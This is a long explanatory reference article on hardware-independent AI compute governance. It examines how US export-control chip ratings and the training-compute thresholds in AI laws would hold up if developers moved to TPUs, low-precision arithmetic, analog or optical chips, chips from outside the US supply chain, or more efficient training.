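# Hardware-independent AI compute governance: rules on data centers, cloud customers and models

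## What would change if AI chips changed?

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power, or "compute", used to train and run it. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and laws on AI itself have since begun to refer to compute. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, puts extra duties on developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Lawmakers wrote most such rules for data centers full of graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly from Nvidia. Other chips now do the same work, and experimental ones exist in laboratories. A rule is hardware-independent if its wording, measurements and enforcement would all still work with a different kind of chip.

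### Machines, units and the places where rules apply

In training, a developer runs large amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well. In inference, a computer runs the finished model to answer people's requests. Training a frontier model (one at or near the current limit of capability) takes tens of thousands of chips working together, while a single running copy may need only a few dozen, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which makes the case for compute governance.

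The line between training and inference has blurred since then. BlueDot Impact's *How could governments help positively influence the trajectory of powerful AI?* describes how developers since 2024 have built "reasoning" models, which work longer on each question and so use more of their compute after training. Training and inference also share machines. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs all its workloads on one pool of compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), so nobody can permanently label a chip there as being for training or inference.

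An accelerator is a chip built or adapted to do the arithmetic of AI models. GPUs are the most familiar kind; Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium are others. A cluster is a group of accelerators that works as a single system, usually inside one data center.

FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP measures the amount of work done, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a machine can work. A cluster that can do 10²⁰ operations per second would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to do 10²⁶ operations, and longer in practice because no cluster runs at its full rated speed. Specialists mix the units up too. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) defines "FLOPs" as a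 rate while discussing legal thresholds that are totals.

Rules on compute can apply to data centers, cloud services or models. A government can license a data center or require its owner to report it, require a company that rents out accelerators to check who its customers are, or make a developer take on duties once a model meets some condition. One company may be subject to all three kinds of rule if it builds a data center, rents part of it out and trains its own models on the rest.

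### Why regulate through compute at all

Sastry and colleagues give four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent.

A large AI data center is detectable from its power use and size. For example, one Amazon supercomputer has 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A server with eight of those chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 2,500 servers draw 25.5 megawatts, excluding cooling. A load that large needs permits and a grid connection, and the building is large enough to find on satellite images, although an owner could hide it underground or inside another industrial plant.

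Compute is also excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, for example by unplugging it. Algorithms are harder to restrict, and the US government failed when it tried to limit access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Third, compute is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips, and each chip has a rated speed, a memory size and a rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Compute also comes from a concentrated supply chain. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data center GPU design, and TSMC in Taiwan made most of the world's most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

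Sastry and colleagues do not sort these properties by whether they would outlast today's chips, but their caveats help to do so. Supply chain concentration is a fact about the present industry, and they say it could change. Compute is detectable now because the best training runs need enormous amounts of arithmetic and chips use a lot of electricity to do it. Quantifiability would survive only in part, because anyone can count machines of any kind, but a count of floating-point operations requires machines that perform them.

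Excludability is the closest to a general property of computing, since any computer is a physical object that somebody controls. But a government can use it only if it can find whoever holds the computers. Sastry and colleagues expect no single actor to control most of the inference chips in phones, because so many people own phones.

*Compute Governance*, an older post on the Alignment Forum, reduces the case for compute governance to two conditions: outsiders can monitor large computing sites, and they can monitor the supply chain for advanced chips. Either condition could fail while the other held. China could build its own chip industry and still need huge data centers. A method that let developers train frontier models on scattered small machines would not change TSMC's place in the chip supply chain.

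### Four changes

"What if the chips changed?" is too vague a question to put to a statute. The later sections put four narrower ones:

1. Developers switch to a different digital accelerator, such as a TPU or a wafer-scale chip (a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, which Cerebras makes).
2. The arithmetic stops being conventional floating point, because the chips use very low precision, analog signals or light.
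3. Developers get chips from outside the supply chain that US law reaches.
4. Hardware or training methods become so efficient that frontier training no longer needs a large site.

This list and the test at the end of the section are this reference's own, and no law or paper uses them. The changes can overlap. For example, a Chinese optical chip would count as both change 2 and change 3.

**Change 1** has already happened. Anthropic trains Claude on a mix of Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. Contracts that Tom's Hardware found in the company's October 2026 share-offering documents show a shift toward TPUs. Two TPU deals, with Broadcom and Google, total at least $275 billion, and a further agreement for 2028 to 2031 may add $125 billion or more. The four deals for Nvidia hardware total about $251 billion,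 assuming the two capped deals reach their limits and the Microsoft deal stays at its minimum.

OpenAI seems to be doing the same, though the evidence is weaker. It intends to buy TPUs, according to one unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to buy Google’s chips as part of its AI build-out* (2026), but OpenAI and Google declined to comment. OpenAI also unveiled its own chip in June and plans to start using it by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI plans to buy Google's AI chips, The Information reports* (2026).

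The shift from GPUs to TPUs affects compute governance less than the size of the deals suggests. ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* notes that Broadcom helps design the TPU and TSMC manufactures it. TPUs therefore go through the same manufacturing bottleneck in Taiwan as GPUs. They also fill large buildings and do digital arithmetic that can be counted. The shift does weaken rules that name GPUs or rate chips by features only GPUs share.

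**Change 2** ranges from techniques in daily use to laboratory work. Low precision is already in daily use. A chip can store each number in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and using fewer bits means each multiplication takes fewer resources but reduces accuracy. For this reason, Sastry and colleagues already wrote "operations per second" instead of "floating-point operations per second".

A model can do much the same job on two kinds of chip with very different counts of floating-point operations. Kashif and colleagues describe a test in which 16 of IBM's NorthPole cards ran a language model with 3 billion parameters, using 4-bit whole numbers throughout, while the GPUs in the comparison kept part of the calculation in 16-bit floating point. A model of that size does roughly 6 billion operations for each word or word fragment it produces (one multiplication and one addition per parameter). Most of those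 are floating-point operations on the GPUs, but almost none are on NorthPole if the term is read literally.

Neuromorphic chips, a more distant prospect, imitate nerve cells and compute with brief pulses called spikes, which occur only when an input triggers them. Kashif and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds are "inapplicable" to such hardware, but their evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. The NorthPole chip ran an ordinary language model using whole-number operations, which can be counted under a threshold that isn't limited to "floating-point" operations. The model was also small, and the test covered only inference.

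Spiking chips are a harder case, as are analog chips, which represent numbers as voltages or currents and add them using the physics of the circuit, and optical chips, which use light. GESDA's *Unconventional Computing* describes optical computing as something researchers are still experimenting with. No developer is publicly known to have trained a frontier model on any of these three types of chip, so low precision is the part of this change that lawmakers have to deal with now.

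**Change 3** has a real example in Huawei's Ascend accelerators, which the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produces. They are in commercial use in China, but outside estimates of how many SMIC can make have varied widely. SMIC also has to work without ASML's most advanced lithography machines. Sastry and colleagues mention an argument that substitutes could produce high-end chips at a significant loss of efficiency. If that loss means the chips use more electricity, a data center full of them would be easier to detect than one full of Nvidia's. Change 3 could then weaken control over supply but make detection slightly easier.

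Regulation itself may speed this change. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that each further hardware control gives rival countries another reason to build a separate computing ecosystem. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, raises a timing problem with proposals to have chipmakers build meters into chips. This is practical only while a few companies make nearly all the chips. Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely, a total of five and a half to eight years. He judges that chipmaking may stay concentrated for about that long, leaving no room for delay.

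**Change 4** is the least advanced, at least at the frontier. It can happen either because developers split one training run across many small sites or because they need far less computation.

Splitting training across sites works at modest scale. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion parameters, on machines spread over three continents. The training took about 6 × 10²² operations by the usual rule of thumb, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. The largest developers have been buying more capacity. ITPro cites a report that Anthropic's April 2026 deal with Google and Broadcom covers 3.5 gigawatts, 137 times the load of the Amazon supercomputer in the 2024 paper. Anthropic can spread that capacity over several sites, but none is likely to be small.

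The computation needed to reach any fixed level of ability falls every year. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, accept that this makes compute less detectable and less excludable. They argue that developers can spend the savings on still better models, so the most capable models will continue to come from a few companies with enormous clusters as long as extra compute brings extra ability. This is a good reply for a regulator concerned with the leading developers, but it does little for one worried about a particular dangerous ability, because the compute needed for that ability falls whatever the leaders do.

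### A test for rules

A rule can depend on hardware in its wording, in what somebody must measure to apply it, or in what makes it enforceable. Take an invented example:

> A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations on GPUs must notify the ministry within 30 days.

Suppose the ministry checks these notices against cloud companies' records and can order chip suppliers to stop selling to anyone who conceals a training run.

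If AI chips changed, the wording of the rules would fail first. If a rule requires notice only for training that uses a certain number of floating-point operations on "GPUs", a company that trains on TPUs doesn't have to give notice. Replacing "GPUs" with "accelerators" fixes that, but the rule still doesn't cover a company that trains in whole numbers. Deleting "floating-point" would cover that company, but the rule would then count a 4-bit multiplication the same as a 16-bit one, although the 4-bit one is less precise and takes fewer computing resources. For a chip that multiplies a whole table of numbers by passing light through it, someone would first have to decide what counts as one operation.

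Good drafting doesn't solve the problem of measuring compute. The ministry would initially rely on the company's own figure. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on self-reported compute, and that none has set up an independent technical means of checking it. One alternative he considers is cloud companies' existing billing records, which show which chips a customer used and for how long but don't cover a company's own machines. Another is electricity metering, which works for any chip, but converting kilowatt-hours to operations depends on the chip's efficiency. If a chip does ten times the work per unit of energy, the same reading represents ten times the training. A third is the internal counters that track operations on Nvidia's H100, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and a different manufacturer's chip may have nothing equivalent.

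Enforcement can fail even when the rule's wording still applies and the computation can still be measured. If the company trains on Chinese-made accelerators in its own building, it still owes the notice and can still count its operations. But the ministry has no cloud records to check the notice against, and its threat to cut off supply has no force because the manufacturer is beyond its reach. If the company instead spreads the run over forty small sites in several countries, it still owes the notice, but the ministry may have no reason to suspect that the run took place.

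The test doesn't detect one kind of failure. If a new method produced an equally capable model with 10²⁴ operations, the rule's wording would still be clear, the count would be accurate and the ministry could enforce the rule, but no notice would be due. Something similar is already true of specialized models. Heim and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. For such models the problem is the choice of trigger (the fact that brings a model under the rule), and defining an operation more carefully would not help.

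## How do current rules rate a chip, and what does the rating assume?

The most detailed legal rating of AI chips is in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the US government's list of goods that may require an export license. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, rewrote the entry in October 2023. To see whether a chip needs a license for China or several dozen other countries, an exporter calculates the chip's total processing performance (TPP) and sometimes divides it by the chip's area. Later rules on sales to China and on cloud access reuse TPP, so its assumptions carry over to them.

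### One multiplication and one addition

Under the October 2022 version of the entry, a chip's rating was its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. One commenter complained that the rule didn't define "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. The agency agreed that the calculation was ambiguous, and in 2023 it tied the rating to one operation, the multiply-accumulate, D = A × B + C. Neural network computation consists largely of this step, in which the chip multiplies an input by a parameter and adds the result to a running total.

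> TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulates per second (in trillions) × bit length

The factor of 2 comes from manufacturers' datasheets, which by convention count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so an exporter can usually multiply the datasheet's operations per second by the bit length.

Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800. In 8-bit mode it does about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 is also about 15,800. The two figures match because Nvidia designed the chip to process twice as many numbers per second when each is half as long.

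Other designs may not behave this way. A circuit that multiplies numbers half as long needs roughly a quarter of the components, so a chip the same size as an H100 but built only for 4-bit numbers could have a higher TPP and still be unable to train a model in 16 bits. If a chip's TPP differs between modes, the exporter has to use the highest.

The strictest controls cover every data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some chips with a lower TPP. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. Under the 2023 rule, a chip can reach 4,800 with, for example, 600 trillion integer operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion floating-point operations per second at 16 bits. Because integer operations count, a chip like IBM's NorthPole isn't exempt just because it doesn't use floating point. In this respect, the export rating is less tied to GPUs than a threshold written in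 "floating-point operations".

TPP is also a theoretical peak, which the rule assumes is the highest rate the manufacturer claims in its literature. If a chip can skip zeros in a table of numbers ("sparse" processing), only its rate without skipping counts. Both conventions suit GPUs because their manufacturers advertise these rates.

### A long list of chips

Entry 3A090 covers "integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units" above certain limits. An accompanying note gives an open-ended list that includes GPUs, TPUs, "neural processors, in-memory processors", vision and text processors, accelerators, reprogrammable chips and chips designed for a single application. The entry applies to TPUs and Trainium chips on the same terms as GPUs, and it also covers a wafer-scale processor if its TPP is high enough.

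Ordinary central processing units (CPUs) show why a long list isn't enough. The note doesn't mention CPUs, although a separate entry for weaker chips does. According to *A Growing Yard*, an analysis by the Georgetown University research center CSET, the agency probably never meant to control CPUs. But designers have been adding circuits that multiply tables of numbers, and some CPUs now exceed the limits. CSET identified three Tachyum processors and Tesla's D1 as possibly needing a full license for China, plus 13 Intel Xeon processors that appeared to qualify for a faster procedure.

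CPU makers rarely publish operations per second, so others have to calculate it. CSET multiplies the operations each core does per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. But a CPU has a base speed and a higher "boost" speed, and CSET found no official guidance on which to use. A hypothetical CPU with 48 cores, each doing 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle, would do 197 trillion operations per second at a base speed of 2 gigahertz, for a TPP of about 1,570. At a boost speed of 3 gigahertz, its TPP would be about 2,360. Entry 3A090 starts at 1,600, so the choice of clock speed can decide whether the chip is on the list.

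A CPU is one of the most conventional digital chips. If how to apply the agency's formula is open to dispute even for a CPU, exporters won't know how to measure an "in-memory processor" just because a note mentions them.

### Whose area counts?

A limit on TPP alone would be easy to get around. A buyer who can't get an H100 could buy four chips with a TPP of 4,000 each. Together they have slightly more peak performance than the H100, but each is below the limit of 4,800. To prevent this, the agency added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters. The October 2023 rule set the following limits for data center chips bound for China.

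| TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to the agency, which can object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Advance notice to the agency, which can object |

If each of the four chips has an area of 400 square millimeters, its density is 10 and it needs a license. To avoid both the license and the notice, each chip would need an area of more than 2,500 square millimeters, roughly three times what standard lithography can print in one piece. Splitting the work across more chips avoids both requirements, because density doesn't matter below a TPP of 1,600. Ten chips rated at 1,590 together match the peak performance of an H100, and none is on the list. The drawback is extra wiring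 and slower communication between chips.

The calculation includes only the area of "logic dies manufactured with a process node that uses a non-planar transistor ...". A die is a single piece of silicon, and a finished chip may contain several. In a non-planar transistor, the part that carries current stands up from the surface like a fin. All leading-edge processors use these transistors, while older factories make flat, or planar, ones. The agency probably wanted to stop designers from lowering a chip's density by attaching cheap old silicon to it.

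A chip made entirely on an older process has a counted area of zero, so its performance density, which is TPP divided by that area, is undefined. The exporter could argue that a chip without a density can't have a density of "5.92 or more". An official could reply that density rises as area shrinks, so a chip with no counted area belongs in the strictest class. The 2023 text doesn't clearly support either reading.

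This hardly matters for digital chips, because a planar one would struggle to reach a TPP of 1,600 in the first place. Analog and optical designs are different, since much of their appeal is that they might get high performance without the smallest transistors. Take an invented optical processor with a TPP of 2,000, made on 300 square millimeters of old-process silicon:

- Sold alone, it has no defined density and arguably escapes the entry.
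- Joined to a modern 50-square-millimeter control die, it has a density of 2,000 ÷ 50 = 40 and needs a license.
- If all 350 square millimeters counted, its density would be about 5.7 and its exporter would only have to give notice.

The optical part performs the same computation in all three cases, but the result depends on the small modern die because the definition of area assumes that high performance comes from modern transistors.

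The gap ends at a TPP of 4,800, because a chip at or above that level needs a license whatever its area, provided someone can establish its TPP.

### How many bits are in a voltage?

The entry refers to "digital processing units", so an analog chip might fall outside it. But nearly every analog AI chip also has some digital circuitry to move data and do the steps that analog circuits do badly, and the chip is covered if that circuitry amounts to a digital processing unit. The formula then adds up TPP over "all processing units", without the word "digital", so the analog part seems to count too. A narrower reading would count only the digital part and give the chip a very low rating.

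Suppose the analog part counts and does 300 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. It still needs a bit length, which the rule defines as the length of the longest number going into the multiplication. A voltage can take any value within a range, so it has no length in bits. An engineer could suggest at least three substitutes:

- **The converter.** If the circuit that turns digital inputs into voltages accepts 8-bit numbers, the TPP is 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800.
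- **The noise.** If electrical noise leaves 64 distinguishable levels, the signal carries 6 bits (2⁶ = 64), and the TPP is 3,600.
- **The stored parameters.** If each memory cell holds one of 16 levels, or 4 bits, the TPP is 2,400.

Rating the chip by its converter fits the rule's wording best, because the converter handles the longest number that enters the multiplication. Rated that way, the chip needs a license. If it were rated at 3,600 or 2,400 instead, its treatment would depend on performance density, which is undefined if the chip comes from an old factory. If the signal arrives directly from a light sensor or another analog circuit, there may be no converter on which to base the rating.

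When a spike arrives, a typical spiking chip adds a stored value to a total, so there is no multiplication to count. One could count the addition as a multiplication by one, but the peak rate would then assume that every input fires at once, which these chips are designed to avoid. The rule about sparse processing doesn't help, because it covers chips that handle both sparse and dense tables.

Entry 4A090 expressly includes analog computers, but only those containing a chip above the 3A090 limits, so it depends on the same measurement. Entry 4A004 controls "optical computers" and "neural computers" without any performance limit, which suggests that export officials can regulate a technology by type. Its definitions are narrow, however. An optical computer's logic elements must be based on "directly coupled optical devices", which may exclude a machine that converts its signals back to electronic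 form after every multiplication. A neural computer must be able to change its own connections in response to earlier data, so a chip that only runs an already trained model may not qualify.

### Memory as a separate limit

TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data, which often limits inference speed. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters that, stored at 8 bits each, take up 70 gigabytes. To produce one word fragment for one user, the chip reads all the parameters once. With a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second, it can do this about 93 times per second. That requires about 13 trillion operations per second, half a percent of what a chip with a TPP of 21,000 can do at 8 bits. Serving many users together uses more of the chip's computing capacity, but a chip with modest TPP and fast memory can still be very good at inference.

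In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) put controls on high-bandwidth memory itself, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in most AI accelerators. These controls are in paragraph 3A090.c (Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*). High-bandwidth memory is also a warning sign for chip factories, which according to CSET must investigate further if a customer's design combines it with more than 50 billion transistors. CPUs rarely use it, so CSET considers the sign much less useful for them. The sign is also much less useful for any accelerator that keeps its data in other kinds of memory.

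The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, made memory bandwidth a formal limit for whole chips. Applications to export to China or Macau had faced a presumption of denial. The agency now reviews them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and if the exporter meets conditions on US supply, security and customer checks. Only exports from the United States qualify. Chips at or above either limit still face the presumption of denial.

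These limits are based on two products, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. President Trump had announced on December 8, 2025 that the companies could sell these chips to China in return for a 25% fee, according to an account on JD Supra, and the rule put that decision into effect. The limits may be reasonable, but the 21,000 figure does not establish the point at which a chip becomes dangerous.

DRAM is the usual kind of separate memory chip. The January rule counts all bandwidth between the processor and DRAM, wherever the DRAM sits, unless that bandwidth already counts as part of the connection to other chips. This prevents some obvious evasions, but the rule leaves out memory built into the processor, which is the main feature of NorthPole and many in-memory designs. A processor with a TPP of 20,000 and all its memory on board would have a DRAM bandwidth of zero, so it would pass the memory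 limit even if it read its parameters faster than an H200.

The rule's testing requirement is better suited to new hardware. An independent US laboratory must test a sample from every shipment and confirm the chip's TPP, memory and connection speeds, so the agency doesn't have to rely on the seller's datasheet. The laboratory would still need an agreed method for testing an analog chip, but at least someone other than the manufacturer would apply it.

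The rule also caps sales of each product to China at half of the total TPP that US customers have received. If US customers have received 100,000 chips rated at 15,800 TPP each, the cap is 790 million TPP, or 50,000 chips. The rating cancels out because both totals are for the same chip. An official could therefore apply the cap by counting chips, even for an optical processor, whatever its TPP.

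### H100-equivalents

Some proposed international agreements on AI use a more intuitive unit, the H100-equivalent. For example, a country might have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 100 H100s. If H100-equivalents are calculated from TPP, the two units differ only in scale, and 100 H100s are about 1.58 million TPP. The November 2026 US rule on remote access uses TPP itself. Its limit of 12 million equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

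Counting H100-equivalents by TPP also has a weakness, because TPP leaves out memory speed. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic as the H100 but faster memory, so it counts as one H100-equivalent even though it is worth more in some inference work. The count also depends on which operations are compared. A chip that does only 4-bit operations, at 4,000 trillion per second, has a TPP of 16,000 and counts as one. If the treaty compared 16-bit operations instead, the same chip would count as zero.

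The H100-equivalent could be more useful than TPP if a treaty defined it by a test. Inspectors would run the same job on an H100 and on the new chip. If the H100 took ten hours and the new chip took five, the new chip would count as two H100-equivalents, whether it computed with electrons or light. Inspectors would not have to decide what counts as an operation or how many bits a voltage represents. But the result would depend on the job. A chip that can only run finished models would score zero on a training test and might beat the H100 at inference, so the treaty would need at least two ratings. It would also require a stock of H100s, or trusted records of their results, long after Nvidia stopped making them.

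### Chips outside US reach, and cheaper training

The rating works well for Chinese accelerators. Huawei's Ascend chips do digital multiply-accumulates, so anyone with reliable specifications can calculate their TPP. But if a Chinese factory makes the chip and a Chinese company installs it in China, US officials can't stop the sale, even though they can calculate the chip's rating.

More efficient training and scattered clusters can both make chips below the rating limits more useful for AI. The TPP limit of 4,800 dates from October 2022. If better methods cut the computation needed to train a model with a given ability by a factor of ten, a chip rated at 1,590 could do what once took a chip rated at 15,900, yet it would remain off the list. Entry 3A090 also exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers neither design nor market for data centers. Four gaming cards just under that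 limit have more combined peak performance than an H100. A developer who learned to train well over slow connections could therefore use hardware that the agency deliberately exempted. The agency could lower the limits, but each reduction would subject more ordinary computers to the rules.

### Can the agency just name new chips?

One answer to most of these objections is that a rating needn't anticipate every technology, because officials can add a new chip when it appears. US export law makes this fairly easy. The January 2026 rule took effect the day it was published, with no prior proposal or public comment, because the law exempts such rules from the usual procedure. The agency can also name specific products. In May 2025 it warned that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend, "risks violating" US rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues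 Compliance Guidance*. The November 2026 rule lets officials notify a company directly that specified items need a license, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

For the near future this is a good answer. The agency doesn't yet need to settle how bit length applies to analog chips, because an analog or optical chip that could train a frontier model would probably attract attention well before anyone filled a data center with it.

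The agency's record with ordinary GPUs is less reassuring. The October 2022 rule limited both arithmetic speed and the speed of connections between chips. According to CSET, designers switched off connection channels and computing cores to make versions they could sell in China, including Nvidia's A800 and H800. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that the agency then dropped the connection limit and added one on performance density, but the new limits took effect only in November 2023. The agency was behind on products from the industry's best-known company for about a year, and it might take longer to notice an unfamiliar chip from a start-up.

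The agency relies less on ratings for chips leaving the factory. Under an April rule, it presumes that certain advanced logic chips fall under the strictest part of 3A090 unless the exporter can overcome the presumption, for example because the agency has approved the chip's designer (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). This puts the burden on the exporter, so officials don't have to spot each new design. But the presumption applies only to advanced logic chips, so an optical processor made in an old factory may again fall outside it.

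Adding a chip to a control list also determines only whether it needs a license. A rule based on a data center's total computing power, like the November 2026 limit of 12 million TPP, requires a TPP rating for every chip in the building. An official can quickly add an optical processor to the list, but someone still has to decide whether a thousand of them amount to 2 million TPP or 20 million. A treaty has the same problem, and fixing it would take longer because dozens of governments may have to agree on each new entry.

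## How do current rules count the computation behind a model?

While export controls rate chips, laws on AI models mostly count the total operations used in training. A developer whose model passes a compute threshold takes on legal duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. Because the total describes a model rather than a chip, it should depend less on hardware than TPP does. Whether it does in practice depends on what each law counts as an operation and how the developer calculates the total.

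### What is an operation?

The EU AI Act has the narrowest wording. Under Article 51 (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if the computation used to train it, "measured in floating point operations", exceeds 10²⁵. Article 3 defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers" (the full wording is in Law Insider's *floating-point operation definition*). A floating-point number is typically an integer of fixed length multiplied by a power of a fixed base. Computers use base two, but in base ten, 6,250 could be stored as 625 × 10¹.

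Under a literal reading of the Act, arithmetic on whole numbers doesn't count. A developer who did most of the multiplications in integers and a few sensitive steps in floating point would count only the floating-point steps. Computation on analog and optical machines wouldn't count either, since a voltage or a beam of light isn't an integer scaled by an exponent.

Regulators can reasonably answer that Article 51 covers "computation" and that floating-point operations are only the unit, just as horsepower is a unit for the power of an electric motor. On this reading, integer multiplications count, and the developer has to convert them to floating-point operations, presumably one for one. But the Act gives no conversion rate, and one for one has no obvious meaning for an analog machine.

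The word "assignment" is hard to apply even to GPUs. In programming, an assignment stores a value. The usual formulas count a multiply-accumulate as two operations and don't count storing the result. If storing it counted as a third, a training run of 8 × 10²⁴ operations would count as 1.2 × 10²⁵ and exceed the threshold.

In the US, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used a wider phrase. It required reports on any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The clause, which the forum user academia_hack quotes in *What's with floating point operations and AI regulations?*, applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined other technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

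California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, keeps both the 10²⁶ figure and the phrase "integer or floating-point operations". It also counts later fine-tuning (further training to adapt a finished model). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same threshold. The version legislators passed in 2025 gave integer and floating-point operations only as examples of "computational operations", but amendments in 2026 brought the definition close to California's. Both states also use revenue tests to determine which developers have the heavier duties.

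Adding "integer" settles the question for a chip like NorthPole. It doesn't help with analog chips and may even hurt, because a lawyer could argue that a legislature naming two kinds of arithmetic meant to leave out any others.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had the widest definition. It created export control entry 4E091, which required a license to export the parameters, or "weights", of a model trained with 10²⁶ or more "operations", unless the developer had published the weights. Operations meant the mathematical operations used in training, "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". An optical machine that trains a model carries out the same mathematics as a GPU, so its operations would very probably count.

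| Rule | Threshold | Integer arithmetic | Analog or optical arithmetic | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Doubtful | Doubtful | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Counts | Doubtful | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Counts | Doubtful | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Counts | Doubtful | In force from January 2027 |
| Entry 4E091 | 10²⁶ | Counts | Very probably counts | Rescinded November 2026 |

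The agency never enforced 4E091. It announced in May 2025 that it would not apply the rule, and its November 2026 rule on remote access removes the entry, according to the National Law Review (2026). The new rule does not replace it with another control on models.

### Two ways to reach the number

Developers have to estimate the computation behind a model because no instrument in a data center measures it directly. The European Commission (2025) describes two methods in the annex to its July guidelines on general-purpose models. Developers may use either, or any other method that in their best judgment is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions.

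The hardware method starts from the machines:

> Training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilization

Utilization is the share of their peak rate that chips achieve on average. Suppose a developer trains on 8,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilization. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, and an H100's peak rate at 16 bits is 989 trillion operations per second.

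> 8,000 × 7,776,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵

The model method ignores the machines. For a common type of language model, the guidelines give this approximation:

> Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that make up the training text. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained the 6 in its notes to 4E091. The forward pass, in which the model processes a token, takes the usual two operations per parameter. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four operations per parameter. If the model in the example has 200 billion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens, the result is:

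> 6 × 200 × 10⁹ × 20 × 10¹² = 2.4 × 10²⁵

The two estimates differ by less than 3%, and both are well over the EU's threshold. The permitted error matters for models closer to the threshold, because a developer who reports 9 × 10²⁴ in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10²⁵.

The hardware method can give wrong results on ordinary GPUs. A developer who combines an H100's 8-bit peak with a utilization figure calculated for 16-bit operations gets 4.9 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 2.5 × 10²⁵. The guidelines count all floating-point operations equally, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, but they don't address integer operations.

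The model method can overcount because it assumes a "dense" model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Using the full trillion in the formula would give 1.2 × 10²⁶, which would wrongly put the model above the EU threshold and the American ones.

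The formula also leaves out most of the work of comparing each token with the others in a passage. The Commission's guidelines treat this work as negligible when the parameter count is well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the passage, a condition that practically every model meets. This looks like a mistake, because the 2020 paper on scaling laws that the guidelines cite uses the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token), not its parameter count. For a width of 16,000 and a passage of a million tokens, the true count would be about six times the formula's. Developers train mostly on much shorter passages, so the overall error is usually small, but the stated condition wouldn't identify the cases where it is large.

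### The same training run on an analog machine

If the developer trains the same model on an analog machine, someone using the hardware method can still measure the training time in seconds and count the machines. But there is no peak rate, for the same reasons that such a chip is hard to rate for export, and so no utilization, which is a share of the peak.

The model method still gives 2.4 × 10²⁵, because the model still has 200 billion parameters and the text still has 20 trillion tokens. The formula counts the arithmetic that the training procedure requires, whether a circuit does it with transistors or by adding currents in a wire.

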